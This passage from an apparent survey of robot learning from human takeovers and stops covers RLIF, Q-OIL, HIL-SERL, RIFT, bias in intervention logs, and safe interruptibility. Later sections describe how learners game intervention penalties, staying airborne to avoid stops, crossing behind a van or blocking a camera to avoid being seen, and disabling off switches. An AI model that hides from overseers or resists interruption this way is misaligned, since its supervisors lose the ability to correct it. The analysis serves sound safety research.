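OHP-RL's preference loss has a similar gap. The loss is the distance from the policy's action to hers, minus the distance from the policy's action to the robot's rejected action, and this difference is then multiplied by the gate. If the robot proposed steering at 0 degrees and she steered at 20, a policy that steers at 20 degrees scores 0 − 20 = −20 before the gate is applied, and one that steers at 40 degrees scores 20 − 40 = −20 as well. Because the two scores are equal, only the task reward can show that 40 degrees is too sharp.

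As with a stop, an algorithm can still use features to estimate the value of other actions, such as reversing. New takeovers can test some of these estimates, because a retrained policy proposes different actions and the supervisor may reject those too. But if the policy never proposes reversing and the supervisor never reverses, no pair will include that action.

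## Treating the takeover itself as a penalty or a reward

An algorithm can also score the takeover itself, for example by penalizing the robot's last step before the takeover or rewarding each step the person takes. *Reinforcement learning* then searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. A robot trained this way doesn't have to copy clumsy corrections, so it can outperform its supervisor.

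### Blocking catastrophes in video games

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an early system that used human interventions to keep a machine safe while it learned. A person watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game. When the machine chose an action she considered catastrophic, she replaced it with a safe one, and the machine received a large penalty. After about four and a half hours, a neural network called the Blocker, trained to imitate her decisions, took over from her for the rest of training.

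The researchers chose the catastrophes themselves. In Pong the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders it was shooting the player's own barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in the first two games. In Road Runner it cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but the machine could earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying the level. An earlier version of the Blocker failed when the machine found a way to die in the top right corner of the screen, which looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data.

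Penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them did not stop the catastrophes in any of the games. Even after the machine had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action drifted between one in a billion and 30%. While it avoided the bottom of the screen, it never received the penalty, and further training overwrote what it had learned.

The labour cost was the larger obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

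seconds per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or a little over four hours. Once the machine had learned to avoid most catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the researchers expected that someone would have to watch for at least a year.

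### A penalty for the step before a takeover

RLIF, short for reinforcement learning via intervention feedback, needs neither a task reward nor a definition of catastrophe. Luo and colleagues give the robot's last step before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other step 0, including the person's own steps. Training works in rounds:

1. The robot acts, and the supervisor takes over when she sees fit, for as long as she likes.
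2. The algorithm labels all the steps, hers and the robot's, and adds them to the dataset.
3. An *off-policy* reinforcement learning algorithm, which can learn from actions that someone else chose, trains the policy on the whole dataset.

Temporal-difference learning spreads the penalty backwards, shrinking it by the factor γ at each earlier step. The delivery robot therefore has an incentive to turn well before the kerb, even if its supervisor always brakes at the last moment. Her braking earns a reward of 0, but so does any other behaviour that doesn't lead to a takeover, so the robot has no particular incentive to copy her.

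RLIF assumes that the supervisor is more likely to step in when the policy makes a mistake. Under the value-gap rule, she takes over 95% of the time after a bad action and 5% of the time after a good one, so the average rewards for these actions are −0.95 and −0.05. If she were less consistent and the rates were 60% and 40%, the average rewards would be −0.6 and −0.4. If both rates were 50%, the timing of her takeovers would give no information about which action was better. RLIF can fail well before the rates are equal, when the signal is weak but still present.

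Luo and colleagues also compare RLIF with DAgger in theory. They bound how far each method's final policy can fall short of the best possible one:

RLIF: min(V\* − V_judge, V\* − V_own) + δε / (1 − γ)

DAgger: V\* − V_own + δε / (1 − γ)

Here V\* is the value of the best policy, V_own is the value of the supervisor's own way of doing the task, and V_judge is the value of the policy she has in mind when she judges the robot. The last term depends on δ, her margin of tolerance, and ε, how often the learned policy departs from the latter two policies. Suppose the best delivery policy is worth 9 points, the supervisor's clumsy driving is worth 6, and she judges the robot by a policy worth 8.5. The first term is then 0.5 for RLIF and 3 for DAgger.

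Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but their proof does not establish this. A smaller maximum shortfall does not guarantee a smaller actual shortfall. The proof also represents DAgger as a policy that maximises the intervention reward under the supervisor's standard, whereas DAgger actually copies the supervisor's actions.

### What the timing was worth in experiments

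Luo and colleagues varied the expert's skill and the intervention rule in three simulated tasks: turning a pen with a robotic hand, walking on two legs and hopping on one. The pen results are success rates, and the walking and hopping results are scores on a scale where a reference expert gets 100.

| Task and expert's skill | RLIF, value-gap rule | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
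| Pen, 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Pen, 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walking, 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| Walking, 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopping, 110% | 109 | 94 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopping, 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

With the value-gap rule, RLIF far outperformed its weak experts. But in the walking task, the simulated supervisor judged the robot by the best expert's value function, even when the supervisor itself walked badly. HG-DAgger and DAgger did not use this value function, because their expert stepped in whenever the robot's action differed enough from the expert's own. When the value function came from a 60% expert instead, RLIF scored 67 with the 20% expert making the corrections. That is still much better than the 20% expert's own walking, and it is a fairer estimate of what a decent but imperfect judge could contribute.

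Random takeovers worked better than one might expect, since their timing was unrelated to the robot's mistakes. On the walking task, they produced scores of 107, 76 and 19 with experts rated at 110%, 70% and 20%. This is probably because the penalty applies to the robot's steps but not the expert's, so the robot avoids it by behaving like the expert. The robot then becomes about as good as the expert but no better. The hopping results don't fit this pattern, perhaps because every run started with some expert demonstrations.

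Copying can also do well if the expert is good and is in control most of the time. When the best walker took over at random and controlled 85% of the steps, HG-DAgger scored 113, slightly more than RLIF. With the 20% walker, HG-DAgger scored 20.

Luo and colleagues then trained a real robot arm under a person's supervision, starting from five imperfect demonstrations. When she touched a 3D mouse, she took control and the previous step received a reward of −1. After six rounds, which took 20 minutes, the arm could insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and it succeeded in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds, it could unfold a cloth with 95% success. A robot can therefore learn from a real person's takeovers without any task reward, at least in tasks like these, where an attempt lasts no more than five seconds.

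### A bonus for the person's own steps

Teegavarapu and colleagues instead reward the steps after the takeover. Their algorithm, Q-OIL, gives the robot a bonus for every step on which the person has control, in addition to the ordinary reward for completing the task. The bonus encourages the robot to explore actions like the person's without treating them as correct. This is sensible because corrections in their participant study implied routes about three times as long as the best ones.

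Simply adding such a bonus to the reward for the supervisor's steps reinforces some of the robot's mistakes. Reinforcement learning algorithms of this type use a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of each action from its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. The bonus therefore also raises the estimated value of the robot's last step before the takeover, which is often the mistake that made the supervisor step in.

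Suppose the delivery robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering the parcel and 0 otherwise, with γ at 0.9. It rolls towards the kerb for one step, then the supervisor takes the joystick for five steps and delivers the parcel on the fifth. The robot receives a bonus of 0.5 for each of her steps. It could instead take another path and deliver the parcel by itself, also in six steps.

| Step | Task reward only | One critic, with bonus | Q-OIL |
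|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's step that prompts the takeover | 0.59 | 2.43 | 0.59 |
| Supervisor's first step | 0.66 | 2.70 | 1.16 |
| Robot's first step when it delivers by itself | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

With one critic, provoking a takeover looks four times as good as delivering the parcel unaided. Peng and colleagues had much the same problem in their preliminary experiment for PVP, when they gave the person's actions a reward of +1.

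Q-OIL uses two critics. The *task critic* learns only from the task reward. The *optimistic critic* adds the bonus to the immediate reward but takes the value of the next state from the task critic. The supervisor's first step is therefore worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.73 = 1.16, and the robot's step before it is worth 0.9 × 0.66 = 0.59, the same as without bonuses. The policy trains on the optimistic critic's values and, with a small weight, copies the supervisor's actions. As the robot improves and the supervisor takes over less, steps with a bonus make up a smaller share of the data, so they influence training less.

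Teegavarapu and colleagues demonstrated the fault in a 20-by-20 grid, where a simulated robot had to walk to a goal. With one critic, the bonus spread to all the states the robot had visited, and the robot got stuck. With two, it reached the goal. In simulated manipulation tasks, success with two critics stayed about the same for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but success with one critic fell as the bonus grew.

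In the earlier comparison with four human supervisors, Q-OIL had the highest success rates, and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. On a real robot arm, Q-OIL's success rate was 10–50% higher than the competing methods' across three tasks, and it required almost 30% less human effort. However, only one person supervised the tests on the real arm.

A test with two-armed robots isolates the effect of the bonus better, because the two methods it compared differed only in the bonus and the second critic. Both fine-tuned a large pretrained policy.

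| | Without bonus | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% | 50% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% | 70% |
| Share of training under human control, bottle | 25.2% | 18.1% |
| Share of training under human control, coffee | 23.8% | 10.7% |

The bottle results come from 30 test episodes and the coffee results from 10, so the bottle gap is much more reliable than the coffee gap. The advantage also depends on imperfect supervisors. When the simulated expert never failed, most of the methods did well, including plain copying.

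### Why the two signs don't conflict

RLIF penalizes the robot's last step before the takeover, and Q-OIL gives a bonus to the person's steps after it. Both signals make the person's action look better than the robot action that made her step in.

An algorithm could use both the penalty and the bonus, provided it treated them differently. In the delivery example, adding RLIF's −1 would lower the value of the step that prompts the takeover from 0.59 to −0.41, while the supervisor's first step would stay at 1.16. The penalty belongs in the task critic, because it should spread back to earlier steps and teach the robot to turn sooner. If the bonus spread back in the same way, it would reward the robot for getting into trouble, so it has to stay out of the task critic. Without a penalty, Q-OIL neither encourages nor discourages takeovers. In the table, the step that prompts one has the same value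 as the first step of an unaided delivery.

*Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pretrained policy fixed and learns a small adjustment to each of its actions. The three robot steps before a takeover receive penalties of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018, counting back from the takeover, on a scale where completing the task earns 10. The penalties apply only to the first two takeovers in an episode, so that they don't outweigh the task reward. Instead of adding a bonus, the system also trains its adjustments to copy what the person did.

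On an easy peg-insertion task, the full system reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it was at 92% after 30 minutes and still needed frequent help. Without the copying, it reached only 20%. So on this task the robot learned more from the person's actions than from the timing of her takeovers, although the timing still shortened training a lot. In RLIF's simulations the timing was more useful than the actions, but the experts there were often poor at the task and excellent at judging it.

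### Takeovers without a label of their own

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system for real robot arms. Its reward comes from an image classifier that recognises when the task is complete, and takeovers are neither rewarded nor penalised. The operator's steps go into two datasets, one of demonstrations and one of everything that happens in training, while the robot's own steps go only into the second. Each training batch draws equally from both, so the operator's corrections are sampled disproportionately often.

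The robots reached 100% success on every task, including inserting memory modules and assembling a shelf. Policies that imitated a similar amount of human data averaged about 50%. HIL-SERL was also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task on average against 9.6. Most tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training. (One of them, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, used demonstrations but no takeovers.)

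Other groups have had less success with HIL-SERL. In a comparison with four participants, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that neither HIL-SERL nor RLIF learned within the allotted steps. In Iavorskaia and colleagues' tests, HIL-SERL did well on peg insertion but failed to learn, in 45 minutes of training, to route a cable around an obstacle and plug it in.

A task reward can also encourage a robot to rely on rescues. Luo and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly giving long interventions that end in success, because the critic then overestimates the value of the states that came before. The delivery example has this problem even without a bonus. The robot's step towards the kerb is worth 0.59 only because the supervisor went on to deliver the parcel. If she had let the robot continue alone, it might have tipped over. Two critics can't prevent this, because the reward for the delivery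 is real, but short corrections can prevent it if the robot then has to finish the job itself.

In one of Iavorskaia and colleagues' tests, a robot had to fit a lid into an opening one edge at a time. HIL-SERL did this in 84% of trials, and in the rest it pushed the lid straight through, which could damage the parts. If a reward depends only on the finished state, a rough method can earn as much as a careful one. Operators may well take over when they see the rough method, but HIL-SERL doesn't penalize takeovers, so its reward doesn't reflect their objection. Res-HIL does penalize them, and it inserted the lid correctly every time, though it also started from a policy that imitated correct demonstrations.

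### When a machine does the intervening

Human attention is still the main resource that all these methods require. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shifts most of the supervision to a learned agent that watches the robot and takes over when the robot stops making progress. The agent relies on a value function trained on recordings of successful and failed attempts, in which value rises steadily from 0 to 1 over each successful attempt.

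The researchers used a program, rather than human takeovers, to teach the agent when to step in. The program searched the recordings for moments when the estimated value was steadily falling, had stopped rising, or had dropped suddenly without recovering. When the agent detects such a pattern, it looks up a similar situation in its memory, picks a better state that a robot later reached from there, and steers towards it. People can still take over if something looks unsafe or unfamiliar.

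Across five tasks on a real robot arm, adding the agent to HIL-SERL cut the share of steps under human control from 34.3% to 14.6%. This reduction is much clearer than the rise in average success from 81% to 88%, which could be chance with 20 test episodes per task.

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng et al., 2026) presents a successor system that reduced human control to 0.77% of steps. The robot still had help for 56% of steps, nearly all of it automatic. A scheduler learns when to leave the policy in control and when to call one of two helpers. One helper steers the robot back towards a successful demonstration, and the other follows a programmed plan. Each call incurs a fixed penalty, and longer runs incur a larger one. The scheduler also regularly withholds help to test how well the robot copes. On a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36% to 91% as it improved.

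These automatic takeovers are poor evidence of what a person wants. Suppose an agent like UniIntervene takes over because the delivery robot has stalled at the kerb. It would do so whether the supervisor hated the idea of crossing there or didn't mind, so the takeover shouldn't change anyone's estimate of her preferences. People's wishes influenced the agent earlier, when someone chose the task and decided which attempts counted as successes. Similarly, the designers chose the penalty for calling a helper, so it doesn't measure how much effort a supervisor would think an intervention was worth.

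The Blocker is different because it learned from a person's decisions. When it blocks an action, it is predicting that she would have done the same, and an algorithm that counts this prediction as a new decision by her will become overconfident. With the numbers from the earlier stop-button example, one stop by the supervisor raises the probability that a plan is harmful from 50% to 78%. If a program trained on that stop then halts the same plan four more times, the probability should stay at 78%. Counting all five as independent human stops would raise it to 99.8%. In Road Runner, the prediction could also be wrong when the machine got into situations the person had never judged.

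Even a human takeover may reflect a teaching strategy more than a preference. Luo and colleagues found that HIL-SERL learned faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore, so a good operator will sometimes not intervene when the robot does something she dislikes. Iavorskaia and colleagues had operators step in when they expected failure, damage or a departure from the task that the robot couldn't recover from. An operator who follows such a rule may have many smaller objections that her takeovers don't show.

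Once an agent handles the routine problems, people take over for a narrower range of reasons. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, people took over mostly early in training, when the robot got into unsafe states. Those takeovers are evidence of what the operators considered dangerous, but they reveal little about how much slowness or clumsiness the operators would have tolerated, because the automatic helpers usually acted first.

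## Why avoiding interventions does not define the task

RLIF trains a robot only to avoid takeovers, so it works only if a policy that avoids them also does the job. *Robust Intervention Learning from Emergency Stop Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives a counterexample from Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land gently on a pad. A simulated supervisor stops the spacecraft when it descends too fast near the ground. With RLIF, the spacecraft learned to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground, so it never completed the task. Its behaviour also varied a lot between training runs, because there are many ways to stay in the air and the penalty for being stopped doesn't favour any of them.

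### Every policy as a point

The delivery robot could fail in the same way. Suppose it is raining, and on each trip the robot either goes straight over the kerb (worth −8 if nobody stops it), takes the ramp (worth 9), or waits at the kerb until the trip times out (worth 0). The supervisor stops it whenever it goes straight and never otherwise.

A policy then comes down to three frequencies that add up to 1, such as 50% straight, 40% ramp and 10% waiting. The possible combinations form a triangle. At each corner the robot always does the same thing, and every other point is a mixture. The number of stops per trip is

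1 × f(straight) + 0 × f(ramp) + 0 × f(wait)

The intervention rate is linear in the frequencies, so a robot that follows one policy on half its trips and another on the rest has a rate halfway between theirs. The rate is highest at the "straight" corner and falls evenly to zero on reaching the opposite side, which contains every mixture of ramp and waiting. Along that side, the average reward rises from 0 at one end to 9 at the other, while the intervention rate stays at zero.

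In longer tasks, the frequencies belong to pairs of a state and an action. The *visit frequency* μ(s, a) is the share of its time that the robot spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. If φ(s, a) is the intervention rule and r(s, a) the true reward, then

intervention rate = sum of μ(s, a) × φ(s, a)

average reward = sum of μ(s, a) × r(s, a)

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the possible visit frequencies form a *polytope*, a solid with flat sides and usually many dimensions. Its corners are policies that always take the same action in the same state. A linear function on a polytope reaches its minimum at a single corner or along a whole edge or side. Corners, edges and sides are all called *faces*, so the policies with the fewest interventions form a face.

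Pronovost and colleagues measure how *informative* an intervention rule is by the spread of true reward across this face, from the worst policy on it to the best. The smaller the spread, the more the rule reveals about the task. Three rules for the robot in the rain give very different results:

| The supervisor stops the robot when it | Policies with the fewest stops | Their average reward | Spread |
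|---|---|---|---|
| goes straight | any mixture of ramp and waiting | 0 to 9 | 9 |
| goes straight or waits | always the ramp | 9 | 0 |
| goes straight or takes the ramp | always waiting | 0 | 0 |

If a supervisor stops every action except the best one, only the best policy is left on the face, and RLIF needs no other information. If she stops only a single bad action, almost all other behavior remains possible, and in a task with thousands of states the spread may be nearly as wide as if she had never intervened. The last row shows that a small spread isn't enough, because the best policy must also be on the face, which means the supervisor must not object to it.

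Real supervisors may not meet this condition. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared their participants' corrections with the robot's actions in the same states at the end of training. The robot's actions were different and at least as good. A supervisor who has her own way of doing the task in mind could therefore stop a robot that has found a better way.

More data from the same supervisor can't narrow the choice within a face, just as more stops at the same kerb couldn't show why she objected to the crossing.

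### Staying close to an earlier policy

Pronovost and colleagues add a second source of information, the policy that the robot had before the supervisor started stopping it. This *prior policy* might come from cloning demonstrations or from training in a simulator. Their algorithm, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), looks for a policy π that gets the highest total over time of

−stop − ω × KL(π, π₀)

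Here "stop" is 1 on a step with a stop and 0 otherwise, and π₀ is the prior policy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities in a state differ from the prior's, and ω is the weight on that distance. When ω is 0, RIFT becomes RLIF.

If each trip involves only one decision, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to π₀(a) × exp(−φ(a)/ω). For a supervisor who stops the robot only when it goes straight, the results are:

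| | Straight | Ramp | Wait | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior policy | 50% | 40% | 10% | −0.4 |
| RIFT, ω = 100 | 50% | 40% | 10% | −0.4 |
| RIFT, ω = 1 | 27% | 58% | 15% | 3.1 |
| RIFT, ω = 0.1 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 7.2 |

With a small ω, the robot no longer goes straight but otherwise follows its prior, so it still takes the ramp four times as often as it waits. The stops provide no evidence that the ramp is better than waiting.

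The guarantee covers only the stops. The prior is one of the policies available to RIFT, at a distance of zero, so the best policy under this objective can't have more stops than the prior. If some policy avoids every stop and has a total distance D from the prior, the best policy's stops add up to at most ωD. The guarantee assumes that training finds the best policy, and that the chance of a stop depends only on the current state and action and stays the same during data collection.

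The reward can still fall when a robot learns to avoid interventions. Suppose a company rule makes the supervisor stop every kerb crossing, even in dry weather, when going straight over the kerb is worth 4. A prior that goes straight half the time, waits 40% of the time and takes the ramp 10% of the time earns 2.9 on average. After RIFT removes the crossings, the robot waits on four trips out of five and earns an average of 1.8.

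Pronovost and colleagues also prove a result about small changes. A slight penalty on stops moves the policy towards the expert's if the stops fall more on what the robot does than on what the expert would do, which means that

sum of φ(s, a) × (μ_robot(s, a) − μ_expert(s, a)) > 0

In the rain, the robot with the 50–40–10 prior goes straight half the time and the expert never does, so the sum is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. If the supervisor stopped the robot only at the ramp, which the expert always uses, the sum would be 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, and training would move the robot away from the expert's behaviour. The result applies to the first small step of training and doesn't imply that RIFT eventually reaches the expert's policy.

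### How well it worked

All the supervisors in these experiments were programs, and most followed a value-gap rule. In Lunar Lander, Pronovost and colleagues used margins of 1, 3 and 5, and priors cloned from an expert, one of which landed successfully about half the time. RIFT had higher success rates than RLIF throughout, and its advantage was greatest when the stops were least informative. Tests with a simulated running robot and a two-legged walker gave similar results. The best ω was larger for less informative stops, but a value within a factor of ten of the best seemed to be enough.

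The researchers chose the three margins according to how well RLIF did with them. That choice partly explains RLIF's poor results with the widest margin, but not RIFT's good results with it.

RIFT also did well with simpler rules. It learned to land under the rule against fast descents, but RLIF did not. Under rules about horizontal movement, RIFT sometimes crashed into the ground, which those rules did not forbid. Pronovost and colleagues then made the speed limit so strict that the expert's own landings broke it. RIFT descended more slowly than either the expert or the prior, and circled back for a second attempt when the first failed. So RIFT can work even if the supervisor objects to the expert's behaviour, at least when a small change is enough to satisfy her.

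In another test, the supervisor made random mistakes:

| Supervisor's mistakes | Success with RLIF | Success with RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 99% |
| Misses 90% of the steps that call for a stop | 45% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of them | 20% | 95% |
| Would needlessly stop 90% of good runs | 67% | 91% |
| Would needlessly stop 99% of good runs | 59% | 61% |

Missed stops make the average penalty smaller, but it still falls on the same steps. If the supervisor misses 90% of the steps that call for a stop, the average penalty on those steps is −0.1 instead of −1. A needless stop does more damage, because it ends the run and the robot learns nothing about what would have come next. RLIF's figures varied widely between training runs, so the differences among them mean little.

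The tolerance for missed stops probably wouldn't carry over fully to people, because the simulated supervisor missed each step independently. Even with a 90% chance of missing any one step, it would catch a bad approach lasting 20 steps 88% of the time. A person who looks away for those 20 steps would miss all of them.

Reaction delay doesn't fit the theory either, because a late stop depends on what the robot did a moment earlier, not only on its current state and action. RIFT needs only a record of when the stops occurred, so it can still train on such data, but the guarantee no longer applies.

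### When the prior is bad

RIFT needs a prior that contains information the stops don't. Pronovost and colleagues tested a prior trained from scratch only to avoid stops. It succeeded about half the time, like the cloned prior, but starting from it gave RIFT no meaningful advantage over RLIF. With a random prior, RIFT did worse than RLIF because RIFT kept the robot close to useless behaviour. With a good prior and ω set to 100, the policy barely changed.

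If the delivery robot's prior makes waiting four times as likely as taking the ramp, RIFT would produce a robot that mostly waits. If the prior gives the ramp zero probability, the robot will never take it, because multiplying zero by anything leaves it at zero.

Research on *reward hacking*, in which a policy does well by a flawed measure of reward but worse by the true one, offers a guarantee about the reward itself. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume that the flawed measure, or *proxy*, correlates with the true reward in the situations that a base policy gets into. If the new policy's visit frequencies stay close enough to the base policy's, they can put a lower limit on how much the true reward improves. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a limit for the worst reward function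 that fits the correlation:

improvement ≥ σ × [ρG − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − G²)]

Here ρ is the correlation, G is the improvement in the proxy in standard deviations, and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the visit frequencies have moved.

Neither group tested this on human stops, but the formula applies if the proxy is the absence of a stop. For the robot in the rain with the 50–40–10 prior, ρ is 0.95, and three policies that avoid every stop have quite different guarantees:

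| Policy | χ² | Guaranteed improvement | Actual improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% ramp, 20% waiting (RIFT) | 1 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Always the ramp | 1.5 | 5.8 | 9.4 |
| Always waiting | 9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Always waiting has the smallest guarantee because the base policy seldom waits. To use the guarantee, someone has to know or guess the correlation ρ, and calculating ρ requires the true reward. There is no guarantee for behaviour that the base policy never shows, because ρ does not measure how bad that behaviour might be.

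RIFT compares action probabilities in each state, but Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing visit frequencies instead. Small changes in these probabilities can add up over many steps. A robot with a 1% chance of leaving the pavement at each step has a 63% chance of leaving it within 100 steps. In their experiments, which included traffic control and language-model training, limiting the change in visit frequencies led to higher true reward.

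### Three ways to lower an intervention rate

The delivery robot can reduce its intervention rate by taking the ramp, as the supervisor hopes it will. It can also wait at the kerb all day, like the spacecraft that stays in the air. Or it can keep going straight over the kerb, but behind a parked van that blocks the supervisor's view.

Crossing behind the van adds a fourth behaviour with no stops, and it is worth −8. The policies with the fewest stops now range in value from −8 to 9, so some of them are much worse than doing nothing. The robot can learn to cross behind the van without any concept of hiding. If it happens to cross there during training and no stop follows, the penalty alone makes that route look better than crossing in full view.

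*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) distinguishes two forms of this third way. A machine can steer towards states where people are less able to interfere, for instance by disabling an off switch. It can also adjust its current actions to avoid triggering an intervention, for instance by choosing ones that merely look acceptable to whoever checks them.

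### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how to train a machine that learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. Their example is a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. Leaving aside the time it takes, going outside gives an average reward of 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside. The operator didn't want this, because carrying boxes is still the more important job.

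Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, not as part of the world it is learning about. In a given situation, the robot follows a separate *interruption policy*, such as standing still, with probability θ × I, where I measures how strongly the situation calls for an interruption and θ is an upper limit that rises towards 1 over time. The limit has to start below 1 because a robot that always halts at the warehouse door never learns the value of carrying boxes.

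A learner is *safely interruptible* if, for any choice of I and any interruption policy, there is a schedule for θ under which the learner's own policy, if the interruptions ceased, would in the long run do as well as the best policy for a world without interruptions.

Whether a learner meets this definition depends on how it estimates the value of the next state. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, action A gives a reward of 1 per step but leads to a state where an interruption can force the robot to take a worthless action. Action B gives 0.9 per step and never leads there. With γ = 0.5 and no interruptions, always choosing A is worth 2 and always choosing B is worth 1.8. If interruptions occur at least half the time in the risky state, A is worth at most 1.75.

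*Q-learning* values the next state by the best action available there, even if an interruption forces a different one. It therefore still learns to choose A and is safely interruptible. *Sarsa*, another standard algorithm, uses the action the robot actually took, including forced ones, so it learns to choose B. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, Safe Sarsa, replaces the forced action in this calculation with one drawn from the robot's own policy, which makes it safely interruptible too. Their proofs require, among other things, a finite number of states and enough exploration to keep trying every action in every state.

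Orseau and Armstrong attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is off-policy, like Q-learning, or on-policy, meaning it learns about the policy it is following. Langlois and Everitt show that this isn't the deciding factor, since a version of Sarsa much like Safe Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interruptions. They also examine methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward, a case Orseau and Armstrong had left open. These methods take every effect of an intervention into account, so they can favour both forms of avoidance.

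| Learner | How it values what comes next | Response to forced actions |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best available action | Ignores them |
| Safe Sarsa | Action from its own policy | Ignores them |
| Sarsa | Action actually taken | Avoids states where they occur |
| Direct search for total reward | Results of whole runs | Can avoid those states and also avoid triggering them |

If damaged steering sometimes turns the delivery robot left when it chooses to go straight, a learner that disregards changes to its actions won't learn to avoid the damage. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can sometimes choose which changes the learner takes into account, by recording the action the robot chose instead of the one it carried out. Q-learning then treats the faulty steering as part of the environment and learns to allow for it.

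RIFT includes a partial version of the same idea. Reinforcement learning normally assigns zero value to everything after a run ends. If a stop counts as the end of a run, it removes all the expected later reward, which can be a far larger penalty than −1. When Pronovost and colleagues treated stops this way and set the −1 penalty to zero, the policy still learned to avoid stops, and its success rate collapsed. RIFT therefore estimates the value of the next state as if the run had continued. If that state is worth 5 and γ is 0.9, a step with a stop is worth −1 + 4.5 = 3.5 instead of −1.

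But RIFT keeps the −1, which conflicts with safe interruptibility. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has already written a correct reward function, so an interruption isn't needed as evidence of what she wants, and the robot should learn as if it hadn't happened. RLIF and RIFT have no such function, so the robot can't ignore the stops if it is to learn what the supervisor dislikes. But counting them as penalties gives it a reason to prevent them.

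The conflict remains under Q-learning, which ignores forced actions but still learns from rewards, including the −1. If the robot can block the camera without losing reward, crossing unseen earns 0 and crossing in view earns −1, so it will learn to block the camera. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot serves the person better by using her decision, which gives it a reason to leave the switch working.

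A designer could train a separate model on the stops to predict whether the supervisor would object to an action, and penalise the robot for predicted objections instead of actual stops. The robot would then gain nothing by blocking the camera, provided that the prediction depended on the crossing and not on whether she could see it. But if the training data include crossings that she didn't stop because a van blocked her view, the model may learn that crossing behind a van is acceptable.

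## Bias from learning only where people stepped in

The crossings behind the parked van are one example of a wider problem. People choose when to step in for reasons related to what the robot is doing, so a log of interventions is a skewed sample of its behaviour. *Coverage bias* means some situations produce many corrections and others few or none. *Censoring* means a takeover hides what the robot would have done next. *Feedback bias* arises because each round of corrections changes the robot, which changes the next round of corrections.

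### Coverage

Suppose the delivery robot meets a high kerb 100 times and a parked bicycle 100 times. The supervisor worries about kerbs and takes over at 80% of them, but at only 20% of the bicycles. The log then contains 80 corrections at kerbs and 20 at bicycles, although the robot meets both equally often.

Weighting each correction by one divided by the probability of a takeover in that situation corrects this imbalance. A correction at a kerb gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and one at a bicycle gets 1/0.2 = 5, so each type of situation counts as 100 examples again. But suppose the robot also passes 100 open garden gates, and the supervisor never takes over there. The log then has no corrections at gates, so weighting cannot make up for the missing examples.

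Takeovers also over-represent recoveries, because they tend to begin when something is going wrong. Recoveries are rare in ordinary demonstrations. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found them in only 3.68% of the episodes in DROID, a large dataset of robot demonstrations, so they had operators record recoveries on purpose. The operators moved the robot back to a familiar position, then finished that part of the task. Policies trained on these recordings together with full demonstrations did better than policies trained on HG-DAgger-style corrections. A large share of recoveries can therefore help, provided the policy also learns from ordinary runs.

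If training leaves out ordinary runs, the policy can forget how to do the task. *RECALL* (Karli and Fitzgerald, 2026) started from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In ten simulated tasks, a program flagged the first moment in each run when the policy seemed to need help, and an expert recorded a recovery from there. The recoveries covered only the five tasks where the policy was weak.

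| Training data | All ten tasks | Five tasks with recoveries | Other five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 59.8% | 32.0% | 87.6% |
| Recoveries only | 28.4% | 0.4% | 56.4% |
| Recoveries and earlier data for the same five tasks | 63.2% | 42.8% | 83.6% |
| Recoveries and all earlier data | 72.4% | 49.2% | 95.6% |

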